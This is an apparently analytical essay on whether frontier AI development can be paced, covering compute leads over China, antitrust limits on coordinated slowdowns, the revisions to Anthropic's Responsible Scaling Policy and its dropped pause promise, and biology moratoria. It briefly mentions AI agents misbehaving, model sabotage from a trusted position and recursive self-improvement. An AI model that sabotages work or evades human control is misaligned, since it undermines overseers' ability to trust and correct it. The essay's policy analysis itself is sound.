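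In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that a few months' lead in research is the wrong measure of how much the US can slow down. He puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, while the Hoover Institution article gives seven to one. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast when the two are equally capable. At that rate, a laboratory that had let its rival catch up could rebuild a three-month lead in a little over three months.

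This makes Amodei's limit look too strict, provided the advantage in computing power lasts. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and America could not, or if export controls failed. He also warns that China could close much of the gap overnight by stealing American models or distilling them (training its own models on their outputs). If distillation is an important source of Chinese progress, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too, and the lead would shrink by less than the delay. Anthropic itself calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies hold a substantial lead in it, which supports Parrack's argument more than it supports a limit of a few months.

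### Investors and shareholders

A company that slows down alone falls behind technically and loses customers and investors. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth was in those shares. Few voters own a stake in a frontier laboratory, but many have pensions that would lose value if AI shares fell, so politicians have their own reason to be wary of a slowdown.

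Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Investors who pay that much expect rapid growth. Yet the shares rose 11 days later when the company announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Investors might be less patient with a delay that let OpenAI take Anthropic's customers. OpenAI, which stayed private, still needs investors for the tens of billions of dollars it is seeking.

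Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and says Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Such competition could help in a stag hunt. If customers rewarded a careful company enough to raise its payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1, the confidence it needed that its rival would also slow would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same reward would not change the company's best choice, because racing would still have the higher payoff in both columns of the table.

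Racing may also be less profitable than companies think. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might have been no slower.

### What competition law allows

Rivals who don't trust one another would normally sign a contract, but competition law makes that risky for AI developers. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as those that fix prices or limit output, and judge most others case by case under the "rule of reason". A shared method for testing models would probably be legal under that rule. A joint cap on training is much riskier for the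 companies because it resembles a limit on output.

An agreement between developers to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. One of the experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents enforcers from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

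Two days after the September endorsements, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would break the law. The next day Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He argued that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He said this was his personal opinion.

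Within the week, a lawsuit also accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The September statements set no limit on anyone's pace, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show an agreement. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep the next statement just as vague.

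The US government's position is not entirely settled. A senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But the administration has scorned the broad exemption that companies sought from Congress and regulators, calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

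The obstacle is, if anything, more explicit in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, its basic competition rule, prohibits, among others, agreements that limit technical development. It exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but an agreement to slow progress would have difficulty qualifying. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. AI companies would be holding back capability rather than a safeguard, but the case shows that the Commission will punish collusion over technical development even without price fixing. The EU's antitrust chief has so far argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, while raising concerns about the need to regulate them.

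Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce polled opposed a special antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. That is probably true of testing and sharing information about incidents, but less clearly true of the limits on development speed that would actually slow frontier AI.

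Competition law mainly blocks private agreements between rivals to slow down. A company can still slow by itself, and Congress can still order every company to slow. That leaves companies waiting for the government, which for now is waiting only for a longer lead over China.

### Could a few leaders simply agree?

Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, doubts that the problem is this hard. The people supposedly trapped in the race include Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who have all warned of enormous danger. They are rich, powerful and unusually good at getting difficult things done. Grace asks what would stop the four if they agreed to pause. She thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to verify and enforce the deal. She asks the same question about China's leader, who has no obvious wish to endanger his own country.

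If the parties are in a stag hunt, talk is largely enough. Each already wants the joint slowdown and lacks only confidence that the others will join, which a few frank conversations can supply much more easily than a treaty. Four endorsements arrived within nine hours in September, which suggests that the endorsers can at least act together. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party would still gain by breaking its word, so they would need checks and penalties as well as talk.

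The four leaders also don't control everything they would have to promise. Amodei now answers to public shareholders, Hassabis works for a company that Alphabet owns, and Altman depends on investors who are paying for growth. Musk has more control over his company but also needs outside capital. A leader who gave up too much could lose the position that made his promise valuable. There are also other developers, and Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that part of the frontier industry does not support pacing. Leicht thinks a single major defector would leave almost as much risk as before.

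China is another obstacle. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", but Singer thinks China's position may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If it does, American leaders who had already agreed on terms would have a specific proposal to make.

Grace's question is most useful as a request for specifics, because "competitive pressure" can come from shareholders, absent rivals, Chinese laboratories or antitrust lawyers, and each calls for a different remedy. The companies could act on some of these themselves. Leicht observes that the industry has not agreed on whether "paced" development would mean a limit on capability, a share of computing power or something else. Each company could publish a proposal without first reaching an agreement with the others, and they could then ask the Justice Department for a business review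 letter on one specific limit. The department might refuse, but it would be harder to dismiss this request as an attempt to shut out competitors than a request for a general exemption.

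## Company promises to pause and how they were rewritten

A developer that won't slow down while its rivals race can still promise to stop if its own model becomes too dangerous. In such a conditional commitment, the company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, lists the safeguards that a model with that capability would need, and promises to pause if the safeguards are not ready in time. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can support the same promise, because those who expect no danger don't think it will lead to a pause.

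Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026. Anthropic has issued eight further versions of its own policy and keeps a public log of the changes, so readers can trace how the promise to pause changed as the condition for a pause came closer to being met.

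### The promise of 2023

The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Models at the time needed ASL-2. A model that could help people make biological weapons would need ASL-3, with stronger barriers to misuse and better protection against theft. Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

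Anthropic wrote that following its safety scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back their release, if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to carry out the safety procedures. The commentator Mowshowitz quotes this sentence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic was to repeat its tests every three months, or sooner if a model's effective compute (a measure of scale that counts better algorithms as well as more chips) had grown fourfold. The tests were also meant to leave a sixfold margin below the dangerous level, so a model that passed could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level.

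Williams and Freund report that a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

### Amendments in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic released Version 2.0 in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have automatically needed stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 instead made that ability a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster preparation.

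Anthropic also broadened the exception to its promise. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

In the same month, Anthropic disclosed some small breaches of the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking. Frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests, which was a fair reason to lengthen the interval, but the company was still loosening a requirement it had failed to meet.

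Anthropic amended its policy in 2025, just before the policy's first real test. In March, it withdrew its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, had earlier cited that promise to a critic as proof that the policy would keep producing conditions for a halt. In May, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. It activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

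That first test went fairly well. To meet the standard, Anthropic had developed more accurate classifiers, smaller models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. It could not be sure whether its new model had crossed the biological threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Because they were ready, it did not have to pause. ASL-3 was demanding, but a single company could meet it at a reasonable cost. The threat of a pause seems to have helped get the work done.

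### What version 3.0 removed

A model would cross one of the next thresholds, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned AI to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy took effect, without AI R&D-4 or the language that implied a pause.

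Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps this split and sets out four thresholds:

| A model can... | Anthropic alone will... | The industry should show that... |
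|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same holds for well-funded groups |
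| Commit serious sabotage from a trusted position | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and how the company monitors it | The model will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Pursue ambitious security projects, log critical development work, test alignment and publish an externally reviewed report | Neither states, malicious insiders nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

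The last two columns differ mainly in whether they require effort or a result. Anthropic can log all its critical development work and still be unable to show that the model is secure against theft by a hostile state. Under the old policy, being unable to show this would have been a reason to stop.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. It found the thresholds more ambiguous than it expected, which made it hard to persuade others that a model was dangerous. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards at the higher levels. The research organisation RAND describes its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

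Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise to pause because it expected that it would have to either pause or break the promise.

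Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. It also took on new duties, mainly a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers some internal models as well as public ones and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists non-binding goals, some of which the company has met. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. Such goals can drive useful work, but Anthropic chose them partly because they were achievable.

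### When Anthropic would still have to wait

An appendix on competitors preserves a limited duty to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and covers two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
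- **All its close rivals are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

It also promises to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if copying it would cost about the same, but it does not necessarily promise to delay while doing so.

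The appendix requires no delay when a careless rival is close behind, or when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. The second rule, matching careful rivals, resembles the sensible strategy in a stag hunt, which is to hold back if the others do. But if two developers adopt the same appendix, are level with each other, and both lack a strong safety argument, both may continue, because neither is clearly ahead and neither has a careful rival to match. The rule can slow a developer only if at least one developer is already safe.

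Anthropic remains free to do more, and it clarified in version 3.1 that it may pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can without a policy.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics point mainly to what Anthropic's staff had said about the policy. When a reader complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pause sentence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses to the mast. Mowshowitz argues that the company benefited from the impression that the policy was binding, because it partly influenced whether people worked for the company or supported it.

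Hubinger answers that he had said where the lines were, not that they would never move. The policy's text supports him, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it and included an exit clause. Williams and Freund note that this clause made every commitment conditional in principle. But in 2023 the clause covered an emergency, and from 2024 it covered a rival passing a threshold first. Mowshowitz points out that under version 3.0, Anthropic may itself be the first to pass a threshold.

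Not all critics want Anthropic to restore its old promise. Habryka calls the earlier policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but wants it to face consequences for having made the promise. Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic withdraw the promise openly than quietly break it later. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, concedes that the company "misjudged what the environment would look like".

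Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later accepted it. They compare three options: Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exit it allowed, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Their argument is a good defence of the 2026 decision, but it makes the assurances of the previous two years look worse, because if informed outsiders already doubted the promise, senior staff had little reason to present it as firm.

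### The threshold arrives

The policy's most demanding threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the cause and further acceleration is likely. For example, if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9), or two years' progress in one.

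In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, checked this with access to the unredacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

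On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on any current model. The prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

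The 2023 promise would have required Anthropic to pause if the safeguards for this level were not ready. Version 3.4 instead calls for the security projects, logs, tests and reports in the last row of the table. Only the appendix could require a delay, and Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead with OpenAI and Google close behind.

Twenty days later, the company announced its delay of at least six weeks anyway. Johnson reports that it had also held back some releases until it could improve its misuse classifiers. A developer may therefore slow down without having promised to, but outsiders cannot hold it to a condition it never stated.

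Anthropic was also under pressure to continue development. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement, a capability that was once supposed to trigger a pause, as the company's core business plan, and reports that Anthropic warns investors it will lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the prospectus, says the company plans to consider revising the policy again to ensure that humans always control the development of frontier models.

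### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, as Anthropic had hoped. Amodei describes one way such practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it.

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns below describe the frameworks they published in 2025:

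| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | No duty to delay | OpenAI may lower its own requirements | Google's adoption of safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them |
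| Duty to pause | Only under the appendix on competitors | Halt development at the "Critical" level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Hold a release at a critical level until the governance body accepts the safety case |

OpenAI's framework came closest to the original form of the promise because it covered development as well as release. It also set the most detailed conditions for lowering its requirements. OpenAI would first have to confirm that a rival had really changed the level of risk, say publicly that it was adjusting them, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry in February 2025, a year before Anthropic did. Google's approach drew far less criticism than Anthropic's, probably because Google's staff had not spent two years describing its framework as binding.

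If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers create, the Risk Report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. None of the three companies gives the final decision to an outsider.

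### Promises made to governments

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, label AI-generated content and report what their systems could do. Nine more companies joined later. Like the Accord of 2026, these commitments describe good practice and contain no condition under which a company must stop.

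In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score what the 16 companies had made public. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

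The study measured disclosure, so a low score might reflect secrecy rather than neglect, and companies have some reason to keep security details private. But they can describe their defences in general terms without helping a thief, and a promise does little to reassure a rival if outsiders cannot check whether it is being kept.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which risk would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The signatories included Chinese, Korean and Emirati companies, so on paper this was the broadest promise to pause that the industry had yet made.

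However, each company would choose its own thresholds and decide whether it had crossed them. The commitments also required every signatory to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, which was much easier to check. Several companies missed that deadline, but a dozen frameworks eventually appeared, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them. Late in 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, so although the promise to publish had mostly worked, the frameworks were a weak basis for the promise to stop.

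### How the promises weaken

The first problem is unclear terms. In July 2026, Anthropic rewrote its research threshold so that it would not count as met if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace was constant or slowing. This is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But METR's doubts concern models that existed one week after the change took effect, and a different definition could have changed whether they met the threshold.

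The company judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold, and it benefits from a favourable judgement. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself recognised that a developer has an incentive not to declare a crossing when doing so brings expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic responded by making the consequence less severe, which may well have made it more candid in November. Giving the decision to an outside judge would have addressed the same incentive without weakening the consequence.

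Clauses that let a developer drop its promise to pause because of competition add to the difficulty. A developer that expects its rivals to use these clauses has less reason to prepare for a pause, and its lack of preparation gives the rivals a reason to use them.

Finally, the promise is easiest to change just before it would apply. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders can object only afterwards. A notice period would make last-minute changes harder. If Anthropic had been required to give nine months' notice before a weaker version took effect, the old promise to pause would still have applied on 10 November, when the company told investors that it had met the threshold.

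## Moratoria in biology

The AI companies that promised to pause kept the power to decide when their promises applied and to rewrite them. Biologists have usually had less freedom, because most depend on outside funding. Since 1974 they have halted, or tried to halt, four kinds of work: joining DNA from different species, editing the genes of embryos that will become children, making viruses more dangerous, and building "mirror" bacteria. The cases differ in who could do the work, which work stopped, who could withhold money or permission, and what was supposed to end the halt.

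### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that a summer course teacher heard her describe the plan and insisted that Berg stop it. Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how easily a laboratory could join pieces of DNA and have bacteria copy them, and with Berg's student John Morrow they soon did the same with DNA from a frog.

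In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and Cohen, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues throughout the world to voluntarily hold off on two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Work with other animal DNA could continue, though the scientists asked colleagues not to undertake it lightly.

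The halt was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to consider setting up an advisory committee at once, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. It acknowledged that there was little evidence of actual danger and that worthwhile experiments would suffer.

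According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but everyone complied. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light. Still, compliance required little sacrifice, because a biologist had to give up only two types of experiment, could do almost anything else in the meantime, and knew that a meeting would soon reconsider the restrictions.

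That meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. Its roughly 150 participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions to match the estimated risk. The summary by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
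|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard and expect it to be minimal | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new but unlikely to be more harmful than its parent | Staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
| Moderate | The organism might well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
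| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, bacteria tested to confirm that they can't grow outside |

This system depended on the weakened bacteria. If a strain could not survive outside the laboratory, an escape mattered much less, so the researcher could use a less elaborate building. Some experiments with well-understood pieces of viral DNA, for example, would move from moderate to low precautions once safer bacteria were available, which gave scientists a reason to develop them. The participants agreed to keep deferring a few experiments that were still too dangerous for any existing facility. These included work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

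On 23 June 1976 the NIH turned these ideas into guidelines for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Judith Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded. A university scientist who ignored the rules could now lose a grant. Companies received no such grants, and although most chose to comply, federal law did not require them to. Congress considered bills ranging from a licensing system to a total moratorium but passed none.

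The NIH relaxed the rules as scientists came to believe they had overestimated the danger. By July 1981 it had exempted work with the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, by then wanted a voluntary code with no penalties, but the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The halt had become a set of rules that officials could loosen one experiment at a time, which was easier to sustain than an all-or-nothing choice.

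### Who was missing from Asilomar

David Baltimore opened the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who controls research, but in the end did not. *Trust in Science*, an article on bans in genetics, quotes Paul Berg's later explanation that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The scientists were therefore restraining themselves partly to keep others from restraining them. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this approach may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has bred distrust in the long run.

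In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work and set up a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood organisers. Scheffler (2025) writes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the board went beyond the federal guidelines. The city's rules also applied to companies, and biotechnology firms came to like them because building in a town with settled rules was safer than building where residents might suddenly object. Greater Boston now has the densest biotechnology cluster in the world. This is one region's history, and its universities would have attracted firms in any case, but it counts against the fear that public involvement would cripple the field.

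Commercial interests were present at Asilomar, though few participants knew it. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Yi reports that Berg knew, and worried that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976. A University of California team later broke the new rules in the race to make human insulin. The guidelines had to work when there was much more money to be made than at the time of the voluntary halt.

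### Heritable human genome editing

Editing an early embryo can change every cell of the resulting child, who may pass the changes on. From 2012, CRISPR–Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made such editing cheap enough for any competent laboratory that could work with a fertility clinic. Berg and Baltimore were among the scientists who called for restraint in 2015. *Trust in Science* notes that they presented Asilomar as the start of the same discussion.

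That December an international summit in Washington concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour of the particular use. Laboratory research could continue. The organisers, who included the American and Chinese science academies, had no power to stop a clinic, and they did not settle who would decide whether a society had reached consensus.

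Governments did have that power. Since December 2015, the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from even considering a trial that would lead to such a pregnancy. A trial needs the agency's permission whoever pays for it, so this restriction, unlike the NIH guidelines, also covers privately funded trials. China's rules forbade the procedure too, but the penalties were weak.

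In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, Berg again among them, proposed a moratorium in which governments would allow no such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use only if it announced its intention, consulted other countries for about two years, and established that its own public broadly agreed. This was a better design than the 2015 statement because it set a time limit and a procedure, and because governments rather than scientists would make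 the promise, but governments never jointly adopted it.

In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. The same year, several American start-ups said they intended to work on embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, announced about $30 million in private funding and said it would study safety before attempting a pregnancy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was an investor and that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

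The scientific norm against creating gene-edited babies was more effective than its critics tend to admit. In the seven years between He Jiankui's announcement and the start-ups' announcements, no other researcher publicly reported the birth of a gene-edited baby, although many had the skills. But the norm depended on reputation, which matters most to people who want a scientific career. Investors don't need a scientific career to fund the work, and they need only one country that permits it.

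### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses to make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. The work requires expensive containment, and in the United States much of it depended on federal grants. Influenza researchers first paused it voluntarily in January 2012. They said the pause would last 60 days, but it lasted about a year.

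In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air among mammals. It could only ask scientists with existing or private funding to stop. The pause would end when the government had a new policy, after advice from an expert board and a round of public meetings. The process had no deadline and took 38 months.

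The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue. Officials could exempt work that was urgently needed to protect public health or national security. A pause like this needs such an exception, since a vaccine might depend on the research, but this one let the agency that funded the research decide how much of it to stop.

The review that replaced the pause in December 2017 had a similar weakness. Before the government funded a project likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus, a panel in the health department would weigh the benefits, the risks, the laboratory's competence and any safer alternatives. But the funding agency chose which proposals to send to the panel, and it sent only a handful over the next few years. Privately funded work remained exempt from review.

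A broader policy on gain-of-function research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and cut off such funding in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing the new policy, and in the meantime the NIH suspended dozens of projects. The order also called for a plan, possibly including new legislation, to cover research without federal funding.

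Withholding money let the government stop projects within weeks, after years of argument among virologists had failed to stop them. But the method is imprecise, and in both 2014 and 2025 officials stopped the work before they had decided which of it was too dangerous.

### Mirror life

Many molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things overwhelmingly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might cause infections that nothing could stop.

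Scientists feared that the body would fail to notice mirror bacteria. Timothy Hand, an immunologist in Pittsburgh, was unworried at first because people can make antibodies against almost any shape. But the cells that detect an invader before antibodies appear use receptors that have a handedness, so they might miss mirror bacteria, he told Ornes (2026) in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might miss them too, which would let the mirror bacteria spread through soil and water.

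Several of the people who warned about mirror cells had wanted to build them. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group with that goal, which included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. She changed her mind after she joined experts from different fields in trying, and failing, to refute the claim that mirror life threatened humanity. John Glass, another pioneer of synthetic cells, told Ornes that he came to see 20 years of his own work as a possible path to catastrophe. These researchers gave up work they had wanted to do, while most signatories of AI letters have not.

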